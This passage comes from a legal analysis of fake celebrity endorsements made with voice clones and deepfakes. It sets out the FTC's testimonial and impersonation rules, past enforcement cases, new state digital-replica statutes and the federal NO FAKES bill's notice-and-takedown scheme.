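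A social media platform that runs someone else's ad cannot use this exemption, but it may not need it. The ban on spreading fake testimonials covers only those about the business spreading them or the products it sells, and the platform does not sell the joint pills. The platform would break the rule if it wrote or created the testimonial itself, so its ad-generation tool is a more promising target for enforcement than its decision to run the clip.

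The FTC set the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation in January 2025. To collect a penalty, the agency must prove that the business knew, or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew, that the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A court then sets the amount based on factors such as the business's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. Only the government can enforce the rule, so neither the actor nor a cheated buyer can sue under it.

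### The Impersonation Rule and its missing extension

The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which took effect on April 1, 2024, prohibits anyone from falsely posing as a government body or a business, or from misrepresenting that one of them has endorsed something. It also protects their "officers", which includes executives, officials, employees and agents.

Some fake celebrity ads already break this rule. Elon Musk runs several companies, so faking his endorsement arguably means faking the endorsement of a business officer. A deepfake of President Trump promoting a nonexistent benefit misrepresents an endorsement by a government officer. The Musk diabetes scheme also used pages made to look like those of Fox News and CNN, which are businesses, so the FTC could act against whoever ran the pages without mentioning Musk.

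The rule is harder to apply to the actor in the supplement ad. Many actors work through their own companies, and the word "employees," read literally, would cover almost anyone with a job. But a court may doubt that the FTC meant a rule about businesses to cover every working person, and the agency's later proposal suggests that it did not.

In early 2024 the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed adding a ban on impersonating individuals, and the FTC announcement cited AI-generated deepfakes as a reason. The proposal would also have made some firms liable for supplying the means of impersonation. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, supported the change as a way to ban fake celebrity endorsements and romance scams. The last step listed in its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* is an informal hearing on January 17, 2025.

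The FTC has not adopted the extension. In June 2026 eCFR's *Title 16*, the government's compilation of trade regulations, still listed a rule against impersonating only government and businesses, and the text had not changed by September. That month the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering a different amendment, on platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* explains that the resulting notice, published on October 1, concerns impersonation of government and businesses. If the FTC keeps that scope, a new rule would cover platforms that carry ads with a fake Musk more clearly than platforms that carry ads with a fake actor.

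The missing extension matters less for fake endorsements than for romance scams, because the Testimonials Rule already covers a seller who invents a celebrity's experience with a product. The extension would mainly help against ads that contain only vague praise and against people who supply tools or services to impersonators.

| Law | Does it cover the fake actor? | Knowledge needed for a violation | Can the FTC sue directly for refunds? | Civil penalties for a first violation |
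|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Yes | None | No | No |
| Testimonials Rule: creating or selling the fake | Yes, if it misstates use or experience | None stated | Yes | Yes, with proof of knowledge |
| Testimonials Rule: spreading a fake about one's own product | Yes, if it misstates use or experience | Knew or should have known | Yes | Yes, with proof of knowledge |
| Impersonation Rule | Doubtful, unless the person represents a business or government body | None stated | Yes | Yes, with proof of knowledge |

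### Public cases over fake celebrity endorsements

Authorities were pursuing fake celebrity endorsements long before voice cloning. In 2009 the Illinois attorney general sued three suppliers of acai-berry supplements and an affiliate marketer, while Oprah Winfrey's company and the television doctor Mehmet Oz brought their own suit over the use of their names. A year later the FTC sued Central Coast Nutraceuticals, accusing the Arizona company of falsely claiming that Winfrey and the television cook Rachael Ray endorsed its acai pills. The defendants settled in 2012 for $1.5 million.

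In a larger case, settled in 2017, the FTC alleged that Tarr, a group of online marketers in San Diego, had sold more than 40 weight-loss, muscle-building and skin products through imitation news and magazine sites with fake celebrity endorsements. The settlement imposed a judgment of $179 million but suspended it once the defendants had paid $6.4 million. The FTC often suspends a judgment when defendants cannot pay, and can revive the full amount if they lied about their finances.

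These sellers used text and photographs, but the same legal theory would apply if they had used a cloned voice. The FTC brought both cases when courts still let it seek refunds under section 13(b). To seek refunds now, it would need to rely on a rule or another statute. Against supplement sellers, it can often use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which forbids online sellers to enrol buyers in recurring charges without clear disclosure and consent. The sellers in these cases also had names, offices and bank accounts in the United States, which sellers today may lack.

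A state attorney general can avoid the *AMG* problem by using state law. California's unfair-competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and up to another $2,500 when the victim is elderly or disabled. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false claims. The state could therefore seek a separate penalty for every buyer, unlike the expert in *Miller*, who could collect only one statutory minimum.

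Prosecutors can charge a seller with wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money by false statements sent over a phone line or the internet. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years, and a federal court generally must order a convicted defendant to repay the victims. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud beyond a reasonable doubt and bring the defendant to court, which can require extradition.

In October 2025 Brazilian police arrested four people over a scheme that used deepfakes of the model Gisele Bündchen and other celebrities in Instagram ads. They identified more than 20 million reais, about $3.9 million, in suspicious funds. Investigators said that most victims had lost small sums and never complained. American buyers who lose $60 on useless gummies may not complain either, and agencies rely heavily on complaints to choose their cases.

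### Cases about AI products

The FTC's better-known AI cases mostly concern what companies promised about AI products and business opportunities, rather than fake celebrity endorsements. The agency announced a group of them in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed like a human lawyer, and it agreed to pay $193,000. Three other cases concerned schemes that promised buyers easy income from AI-powered online shops. Ascend Ecom had allegedly defrauded customers of at least $25 million, and FBA Machine of more than $15.9 million. The owner of the third, Ecommerce Empire Builders, agreed in May 2025 to stop selling business opportunities and to hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC case list.

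These companies had allegedly exaggerated what their own products could do, a practice known as AI-washing, and none had faked a celebrity. The case closest to fake endorsements concerned Rytr, whose writing tool generated customer reviews. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025.

DLA Piper counted thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026. In the latest, three marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over a tool that supposedly listened to conversations through people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the tool did not exist and that the companies were reselling email lists. Seven of the last eight cases involved claims made to other businesses.

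AI-washing cases are easier to bring than fake-endorsement cases because the company advertises under its own name, its customers know whom they paid, and investigators can compare the product with the promise. The seller behind a fake endorsement is often anonymous. The FTC's priorities also play a part. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that the agency's AI cases encourage growth in the AI market by targeting deceptive companies. That goal naturally leads the agency to companies that sell AI. More recently, the agency has turned its attention to platforms. Its consumer-protection director, Chris Mufarrige, told WSB-TV that platforms are not doing enough about imposter scams.

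### Industry self-regulation

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971 to review ads and settle disputes out of court. The division can examine an ad on its own initiative or after a competitor complains, and it asks the advertiser to change or withdraw misleading claims. Protzmann, who works there, says the division applies ordinary endorsement principles to AI-generated people. Compliance is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses, the division can refer the case to the FTC. This works for brands that care about their reputation and plan to stay in business, but an anonymous supplement seller has little reason to reply.

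### The foreign supplement seller

The seller of the joint pills has broken section 5 and both bans in the Testimonials Rule by creating the fake and spreading it to promote its own product. Being based abroad is no defence. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 confirms that the FTC can act against foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States.

The maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. It would be about $531,000 if each of the ten ad variants counted as one violation, and about $106 million if each of 2,000 sales did. Courts can impose far less. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), a case about breach of an earlier FTC order, a federal appeals court treated almost 18 million mailings as separate violations and upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

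The FTC would have a better chance than the actor of finding the seller. The actor would first have to file a "John Doe" lawsuit, but the FTC can send the platform and the payment processor civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, without filing one. It can also ask a court to freeze the seller's assets and appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the business. Courts did this in the three online-shop cases in Operation AI Comply.

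Any refunds would go to buyers, including the viewer who lost $400. The actor would receive nothing, though an injunction would stop the seller from using the fake. Once the money has left the country, the FTC has much the same difficulty recovering it as a private claimant. The FTC also chooses its own cases, and a buyer cannot make it take one.

### An honest brand with a dishonest affiliate or agency

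Now suppose an established American company makes the joint pills and sells them through affiliates. One affiliate clones the actor's voice and runs the ads without telling the company. The affiliate is clearly liable because it created a fake testimonial and counts as a "business" under the rule, since it sells marketing services.

Whether the brand is liable depends on its relationship with the affiliate and on what it could have noticed. Under section 5, a company can be liable for false claims by people it has authorised to sell for it. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), a promoter of a real-estate course argued that outside telemarketers had made the misleading claims. The Ninth Circuit held the promoter responsible because the telemarketers had acted within their authority, and upheld a judgment of about $17.8 million. An affiliate who picks its own ads and works for many brands is more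 independent than a hired telemarketer, so the brand could argue that the affiliate was not its agent.

Under the Testimonials Rule, the FTC would have to show that the brand caused the ad to circulate and should have known that it was fake. FTC staff tell companies to watch for red flags, such as a person who praises a product and only afterwards asks for a sample. A celebrity's appearance in an ad is an unusually clear red flag, because a company knows which celebrities it has hired. The brand would have little defence if its marketing manager saw the actor in an affiliate's ad and did not ask who had arranged it, or if customers kept mentioning the actor in their emails.

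The brand has a better defence if the affiliate hid the ads from it, for example through cloaking. Under the Endorsement Guides, advertisers should instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. Doing so makes enforcement less likely, but it is not a safe harbor. Sensible precautions for an affiliate programme would include approving ads in advance, searching public ad libraries for the brand's name and withholding commission on suspicious sales. A brand that took these steps and still missed the fake would probably have to stop the ads, but the FTC would struggle to get penalties from it. The "should have known" standard still exposes more brands to liability than the knowing-use requirement in California's section 3344.

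An advertising agency that makes a fake endorsement is easier to hold liable than one that only places the ad. The FTC has said that agencies count as businesses under the Testimonials Rule, and the rule's ban on creating a fake has no "should have known" condition. An agency that only places an ad made by someone else can still be liable under the Endorsement Guides if it knew or should have known that the endorsement was deceptive. In 2018 the agency Marketing Architects paid $2 million to settle claims by the FTC and the state of Maine over radio ads it had written for a client. The ads promoted weight-loss products and allegedly included invented testimonials.

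Companies that connect brands with affiliates can also be liable. LeadClick ran a network whose affiliates promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court in New York held that a company is liable for other people's deception if it knows about the deception and either takes part or has the authority to control the content. LeadClick's staff knew about the fake sites, had the power to reject them and sometimes told affiliates what to change. The court upheld an order to pay $11.9 million.

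## Likeness needs its own law: state statutes on digital replicas

Actors' unions, record companies and many state legislators think older law leaves people too exposed to digital replicas. They want statutes that expressly mention replicas and, in some cases, apply to people other than the advertiser. Eight states had passed such laws by the summer of 2026, according to the legal blog Byte Back: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. The laws differ a good deal, and several would not help the victim of a fake endorsement.

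### Gaps in the older law

Before 2024, a celebrity's protection against a cloned voice depended heavily on the state. Even in Tennessee, home to Nashville's music industry, the 1984 statute protected only a person's name, photograph and likeness. It would not have covered a radio ad in which a clone of a country singer's voice recommended a truck without naming the singer. A star could try a common-law claim like Bette Midler's, but a local doctor with an ordinary voice could not count on one. The older statutes also apply to people who use a likeness and contain little about those who supply the tools.

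Other claims fill these gaps only partly. The law firm Dinsmore, in *NIL Rights in the Age of AI Deepfakes*, notes that a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A false light claim requires a misleading portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A fake ad in which an actor praises a harmless vitamin may not meet that standard. Dinsmore also considers consumer confusion hard to prove under the Lanham Act, but this is less convincing for ads that sellers design to look genuine.

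The gaps are smaller for advertising than for deepfakes in general, because a typical fake endorsement is plainly commercial and shows the celebrity's face. Courts can also apply old wording to new technology. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors lost their trademark claims against an AI company, but the judge let them pursue claims over their cloned voices under New York's sections 50 and 51. New statutes can therefore add the most in cases involving audio-only ads, victims who are not famous, or defendants other than the seller.

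### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on July 1, 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. The definition therefore covers voice clones, and a claimant doesn't have to be a professional singer or widely known.

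The act, *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), creates three grounds for a lawsuit. The first covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness in advertising without consent. The second covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it. Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state publicity laws, calls the second ground a significant expansion because it is not limited to advertising.

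Under the third ground, people who distribute an algorithm, tool or service are liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual", and if they know that the individual did not authorise making that likeness available.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) read this clause as aimed at any AI model or platform that lets users create AI-generated audio. But the wording it quoted refers to "an individual's" likeness, while the enacted text requires a particular individual's. That difference favours the makers of general tools, because a program that clones whatever voice the customer uploads, unlike a ready-made "Mark Cuban voice", does not exist mainly to produce one person's voice. The cloning website with more than two million voice models is a harder case, because a court could look at the site as a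 whole or at each model separately. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, noted that courts had yet to interpret "primary purpose or function".

A successful claimant can get an injunction and recover actual damages and the defendant's profits. The act sets no minimum award, and it provides for legal fees and triple damages only when the victim is a member of the armed forces. It therefore offers little money to a doctor whose endorsement has no market price. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on behalf of its artist, which helps when the artist cannot afford to sue. A violation is also a misdemeanour.

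Tennessee's legislature also made a less noticed change to the exemption for advertising media. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that ran an unlawful ad used to be exempt unless they knew the use was unauthorised. They now also lose the exemption if they "reasonably should have known", according to the marked-up statute published by Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024). The list of media is open-ended, so a court could include social platforms. A platform that lost the exemption would not automatically be liable, because the celebrity would still have to prove one of the three grounds, each of which requires some form of knowledge.

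No published decision appears to have applied the tool clause. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the act over a commercial that allegedly used a tribute singer to imitate him. The case involves a human imitator, so it could test the new definition of "voice" but not the liability of AI developers.

### Illinois and people who help

Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act, effective January 1, 2025. The state already prohibited using a person's identity for commercial purposes without written consent, and this ban has no knowledge requirement. *Public Act 103-0836* added two rules about replicas.

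One Illinois provision prohibits distributing a recording or video to the public with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorised digital replica. Under another, anyone who "materially contributes to, induces, or otherwise facilitates" such distribution by another person may be liable, but only if they already had actual knowledge of that person's infringement. Unlike Tennessee's tool clause, this rule does not depend on a product's main purpose. The supplier of a general-purpose tool can therefore be liable if it keeps helping a customer after learning of the customer's infringement.

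Companies that only store, transmit or provide access to material for users have a safe harbor from the helper rule. To keep it, they must not know about the unauthorised replica or wilfully ignore signs of it, and must remove it quickly once they know or receive written notice. The act borrows its other conditions from section 512 of federal copyright law, the source of the notice-and-takedown system. Under that section, a host can lose protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. A platform that reviews an ad and charges to show it may fit that description better than one that hosts a free post.

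Some platforms may still not need the safe harbor, because the act cannot be read in a way that conflicts with Section 230. If that federal law bars a claim against a platform, the Illinois helper rule cannot be used to bring it.

Illinois's definition requires a replica to be part of a work in which the person "did not actually perform or appear". Many sellers put cloned speech over a genuine interview, so a defendant could argue that the celebrity did appear. The celebrity could answer that the ad is a new work and that the speech in it is entirely synthetic. Courts have good reason to accept that answer, but the California and New York statutes avoid the dispute by expressly covering real performances that someone has materially altered.

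### California's changes to section 3344

California has amended its main publicity statute twice since 2025. The first bill, SB 683, was meant to speed up relief. A claimant can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant in urgent cases before the other side has responded. If the order requires the defendant to take down the likeness, they must do so within two business days of receiving it, unless the judge sets a different deadline. This is useful against an American brand or affiliate, but not against a seller who ignores court orders.

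The second bill, SB 1111, settles whether section 3344 covers cloned voices, which *Midler* left open. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and under California's usual timetable it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), adds digital replicas to the meaning of "voice" and "likeness" in the section, so sellers will no longer be able to argue that a clone is merely an imitation outside the statute. The bill keeps the $750 minimum and the exemption for advertising media that did not know the use was unauthorised, which makes California more lenient towards them than Tennessee.

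SB 1111 also changes the criminal law so that using a digital replica with intent to impersonate someone now counts as false impersonation for crimes that require it. These crimes include taking money meant for the person impersonated and impersonating someone online to defraud. The second fits a fake endorsement more closely. Prosecutors would have to bring the charges, but a conviction could lead to repayment for cheated buyers, who cannot sue under section 3344.

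California has been less willing to put duties on the companies that make the tools. Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 11, in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026) analysis attributes the veto to a consumer-warning requirement, which the 2026 bill left out. Another proposal, the Digital Dignity Act, would have required large platforms that let users create replicas to give users a way to revoke access to their own replicas and to have a process for handling reports of unlawful ones, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1142* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026) shows that the bill stalled in committee in May 2026.

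### New York's protection for the dead

New York's replica statute concerns people who have died. Lawmakers amended section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law in December 2025, and the change took effect immediately. Producers now need the heirs' consent to use a replica of a dead person in a film, a recording or a live musical performance, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*.

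The section protects only people who lived in New York when they died. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that it covers performers and other "deceased personalities", whose identity must have had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. A company that faked a dead New York actor's praise for its pills could be liable under this law. A living actor still has to sue under section 51, which has a one-year deadline.

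### Washington and other recent statutes

Washington's broader law, which took effect in June 2026, adds "forged digital likenesses" to the state's publicity statute. To qualify, a likeness must be indistinguishable from a genuine depiction, misrepresent what the person looked like, said or did, and be likely to deceive a reasonable person. IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* notes that the statute protects everyone, famous or not, wherever they live or lived.

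The remedies in Washington's amended law suit people who do not sell endorsements. The law allows a civil penalty of $3,000, along with actual damages and profits, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). A victim of a forged likeness can also recover for suffering, humiliation and injury to reputation. A doctor whose patients saw an AI clone of them recommending a fake diabetes cure could claim for those harms without proving what an endorsement would have cost.

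However, some fakes have visible flaws and still fool people who watch them on a phone. If a court interprets "indistinguishable" to mean that even an expert couldn't spot the difference, the new provisions may not cover these ads. The older ban on using someone's identity in advertising would still apply.

Montana's law on names, voices and visual likenesses took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026) reported that Hawaii's governor signed bills against deepfakes that summer. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) found that newer proposals on digital replicas vary more than the earlier laws on political and sexual deepfakes, with different approaches to contracts, enforcement and rights after death. Existing rights after death last from 10 to 100 years.

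The table compares the rules on fake endorsements attributed to living people in the four states with the best-known replica laws. It includes California's 2027 changes but does not cover any protection that Section 230 gives platforms.

| | Tennessee | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can sue** | The person copied, or a record company with an exclusive contract | The person copied, or a record company with an exclusive contract | The person copied | The person copied |
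| **Advertiser's knowledge** | Knowing use | None for commercial use | Knowing use | None, except for exemplary damages |
| **Minimum award** | None | $1,000 | $750 | None |
| **Platform that runs the ad** | Liable if it knowingly distributes an unauthorised likeness; loses the media exemption if it should have known | Liable if it distributes the replica or helps the seller after gaining actual knowledge | Exempt as an advertising medium unless it knew | No special rule |
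| **Maker of the tool** | Liable if the tool is mainly for producing one person's likeness and the maker knows there is no authorisation | Liable if it helps a distributor after gaining actual knowledge | No special rule | No special rule |

### Replica laws that do little about fake endorsements

Two California laws from 2024 mainly responded to worries in the entertainment industry. One of them, AB 2602, makes a term in a performer's contract unenforceable if the term would let a company use a replica in place of the performer's own work, does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing the performer. Illinois passed a similar law, HB 4762, alongside its publicity amendments. These laws could matter if an advertiser claims that an old contract gave it permission, as in the disputes over how much a model or influencer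 agreed to. They are irrelevant to a seller who never had a contract with the celebrity.

AB 1836, which covers only dead celebrities, lets their estates sue over digital replicas in films, recordings and similar works. Estates can recover $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, according to the California Senate's *SB 1111* analysis. California already let estates sue over advertising that used a dead celebrity's likeness, so AB 1836 adds little protection against fake endorsements.

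Disclosure laws for synthetic performers also do not cover fake celebrity endorsements, because they apply only to invented people. New York fines an advertiser $1,000 for a first failure to disclose and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio ads and ads that use AI only for translation, as Huamani reported in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). California followed in September 2026 with SB 1050, which covers audio, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). If the seller of the joint pills replaced the actor with an invented doctor, the disclosure laws would apply instead of the publicity laws.

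### Free speech

Most replica statutes make exceptions for news, commentary, satire and similar uses, because the First Amendment protects realistic depictions of real people in many settings. In *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), the Ninth Circuit overturned a $3 million award to the actor Dustin Hoffman over a magazine picture. The magazine had digitally put his head on a model's body in designer clothes, and the court treated the picture as editorial content rather than advertising.

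Tennessee exempts news, criticism, parody and fleeting uses, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment already protects the use, so a defendant still has to win the constitutional argument. Illinois's exceptions do not carry that condition, but its exception for documentaries and other portrayals of real people generally does not apply if the replica gives the false impression of an authentic recording.

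Washington's law carries the largest constitutional risk because it extends to non-commercial uses. IP & Media Law Updates asks whether a news organisation could be liable for a digital reconstruction of an event, even if it is clearly labelled, and expects a First Amendment challenge. The same article doubts that Washington can always apply its law to people with no connection to the state. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld the state's publicity law in a dispute over Jimi Hendrix merchandise, even though Hendrix had lived in New York. However, the court limited its ruling to sales in Washington.

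These problems would rarely help someone who sells pills with a fake endorsement. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a court could strike down Washington's rule for non-commercial uses while leaving its rule for advertising in place. Disclosure laws raise a different issue because they also burden honest advertisers. The ad industry argued that SB 1050 "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

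### The supplement ad in Tennessee and Illinois

Suppose the fake ad showing the actor endorsing joint pills ran in both Tennessee and Illinois, and the actor can rely on either state's law. The seller is liable under both. Tennessee requires a knowing use, which the cloning would show, and Illinois requires only that the seller lacked written consent. The new statutes add little to the actor's case against the seller, and they don't make it easier to collect from a seller abroad.

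The developer of the cloning tool would probably win in Tennessee. The seller uploaded 30 seconds of the actor's speech to a program that copies any voice, so the program's main function is not to produce this actor's voice. The actor could argue that the voice file in the seller's account is itself a tool with only that function. But the developer failed to ask for proof of consent, which is different from knowing that the actor had refused.

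In Illinois, the developer's liability depends on what it does after it learns about the ad. Before then, it is not liable for helping the seller. Suppose the actor sends the developer the ad and a signed statement that he or she never agreed to it. If the developer closes the seller's account, it has probably done enough to avoid liability. If it leaves the account open and the seller uses it to make and distribute more videos, the actor has a plausible claim, provided the court accepts that cloned speech over real footage is a replica.

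The actor has a similar problem with the platform, because nobody had complained while the ad was running. A complaint would give the platform knowledge in both states, and in Illinois the platform would have to remove the ad quickly to use the safe harbor. The seller could then upload the same clip from another account. Under copyright's takedown system, which Illinois copied, a host notified about one upload generally does not have to look for others, so the actor might have to send a new complaint for each upload.

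In Illinois, the actor could also argue that the platform itself used the actor's name to sell the pills, because its ad-generation tool wrote headlines containing the name. The state's ban on commercial use has no knowledge requirement. The platform would reply that the seller used the name and the tool only followed instructions. Even if an Illinois court agreed with the actor, Section 230 might block the claim.

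### Federal pressure on state AI laws

The federal government may yet limit these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding.

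An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and states kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington to endorse a policy of industry self-regulation.

Publicity laws are less exposed to this campaign than rules written specifically for AI. California's section 3344 dates from 1971 and applies to stolen photographs as well as clones. Tennessee's tool clause and the disclosure laws for synthetic performers are easier targets because they regulate particular technologies or how companies use them. Congress could also displace state replica laws more selectively by creating a national right, as the NO FAKES bill would.

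## Likeness needs its own law: the federal NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill, S. 4591, would give each person a federal right to decide who may use a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. Its full name is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* traces it to a 2023 draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported the current text, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), on June 24, 2026, to replace the version the sponsors introduced in May.

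The bill would change the law on fake endorsements most for platforms, which could no longer rely on Section 230 if they ignored a proper complaint. Sellers are already liable under state law. Makers of general-purpose cloning tools would face little risk of liability, and cheated buyers could not sue under the bill.

### The right and the two prohibited activities

The bill's definition of a digital replica covers only "highly realistic" representations, but it includes real recordings if someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the person's appearance. A real interview dubbed with cloned speech would therefore probably count, but whether it would under the Illinois statute is uncertain. Names and unaltered photographs are not replicas, so a headline using the actor's name would still fall under older law.

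A living person could license the right but not sell it. A licence could last up to 10 years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. That requirement would help in disputes like Molly Tranchin's with EBY, where Tranchin agreed to some uses of her image but not others. After death the right would pass to the heirs for 10 years. They could renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept up authorised public use of the voice or likeness.

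The bill prohibits making a digital replica available to the public without the right holder's permission, whether or not the replica is in an ad. It also prohibits distributing a tool made to produce unauthorised replicas of identified people.

Under the bill, an advertiser would be liable only if it knew that the replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided finding out. The seller who cloned the actor's voice clearly meets that test. An honest brand whose affiliate secretly made the fake could avoid liability by removing the ad as soon as feasible after learning of the fake. This standard is less strict for brands than the "should have known" test in the FTC's Testimonials Rule.

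Neither an "AI-generated" label nor a notice that the celebrity had not authorised the replica would be a defence. Like the right of publicity, the new right depends only on consent. The actor would have three years to sue from when they discovered the ad or should have discovered it. New York allows one year under section 51.

The committee added a defence for "purely coincidental" resemblance. It would protect a company whose invented spokeswoman happened to look like a real person, but only if that person had no public recognition or their likeness had no commercial value.

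### Notice, takedown and matching

A social platform would be liable only if its registered agent had received a valid written notice or court order about the material, or if the platform had wilfully avoided receiving one. The sender must sign the notice, identify the person copied, tell the platform where to find the ad, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. Without such a notice, Mark Cuban's accusation that Facebook knew about the fake diabetes ads would not be enough to make Facebook liable, nor would internal documents about scam advertising in general.

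The platform could then keep its safe harbor by removing the ad "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and promptly telling both sides it had done so. The bill sets no deadline in hours. Many ads in the Musk scheme disappeared within a day or two anyway, so victims might gain more from the rule on repeat uploads.

That rule would require a platform to remove later copies that match the *digital fingerprint* of the material in the notice, an identifier that software computes from a file. One common kind, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if anyone alters the file, so a seller could defeat it by trimming a second from the video. Other techniques recognise lightly edited copies, but the bill lets the platform choose. The bill also requires near certainty that a fingerprint will not match different material. This protects lawful videos from mistaken removal, but the rule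 would do little against a page running 177 versions of an ad.

The matching duty covers only copies uploaded after the platform has processed the notice. If the actor complained about one of the ten supplement ads, the other nine could stay up until a notice identified them too. The libertarian Cato Institute's *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra, 2026) is therefore wrong that platforms would have to find all "current and future" content containing the replica.

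Whoever posted the material could send a counter-notice, a procedure that Manatt lists as new in 2026. They would have to sign it before a notary, give a contact address, accept service of a lawsuit and swear to their reasons for believing the removal was a mistake. A fraudulent seller is unlikely to do this, but an honest comedian would have to meet the same requirements. The platform could then choose to restore the material after 14 days, but it would have to remove it again if the claimant sued. Anyone who knowingly made a false claim in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000.

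The bill would also make it easier to identify the seller. The actor could get a court clerk to issue a subpoena for the seller's identity by submitting a copy of the notice and a sworn declaration, without first filing a "John Doe" lawsuit.

### Paid ads and ad networks

The bill seems aimed mainly at ordinary uploads, such as fake songs, and its rules fit paid ads awkwardly. Its main category of "online service" is a website or app that "predominantly provides public access to user uploaded material". That material must come from a "consumer end user", which hardly describes a company buying ads. But the test applies to the service as a whole, and Facebook would probably meet it because of its users' posts. The notice and matching rules would then cover its ads too. The bill limits the equivalent rules for music services to recordings that users upload, but sets no such limit for social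 platforms.

A platform might argue that its advertising business is a separate service. The bill treats an "advertising service or network" as an online service only if it has registered an agent with the Copyright Office, and registration is optional for ad networks. A registered network would have to remove the ads named in a notice and have a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts, but it would not have to look for matching copies. A social platform would have to look for copies but would not need a repeat-violator policy. For fake endorsements, these duties should be reversed, because the pages behind the Musk ads often stayed up and posted new versions.

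An ad network that had not registered would fall under the general knowledge rule. Its knowledge could come from any source, such as a news report about a particular ad, not only from a formal notice. But it would avoid the highest damages, and the actor could not use the clerk's subpoena against it, so some networks might decide not to register.

| Defendant | When it becomes liable | Minimum damages |
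|---|---|---|
| Seller or affiliate | It publishes the replica, knowing or wilfully avoiding knowledge that it is unauthorised | $5,000 per work for an individual, $25,000 for a company |
| Social platform | It receives a valid notice and fails to remove the ad or later matching copies | $25,000 per work with a good-faith effort to comply; otherwise $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
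| Registered ad network | It receives a valid notice and fails to remove the ad, or has no repeat-violator policy | Same as a social platform |
| Unregistered ad network | It knows about the particular replica and fails to remove it promptly | $25,000 per work |

The bill is also unclear about replicas that a platform makes itself. The notice rule protects a registered ad network only for material that someone else placed on its service, but the rule for social platforms has no such condition. A social platform whose ad tool generated a new clip of the actor could therefore argue that it owed nothing until the actor sent a notice, though a court might be reluctant to read the bill that way.

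### Makers of general tools

A toolmaker would be liable if its product met any one of three tests:

- The maker primarily designed it to produce replicas of specifically identified people without authorisation.
- It has only limited commercial use apart from producing such replicas.
- The maker markets it for that purpose, or knows that a partner is doing so.

The maker must also know that the product fits one of these descriptions, or wilfully avoid knowing. The tests resemble those in copyright law for tools that break digital locks.

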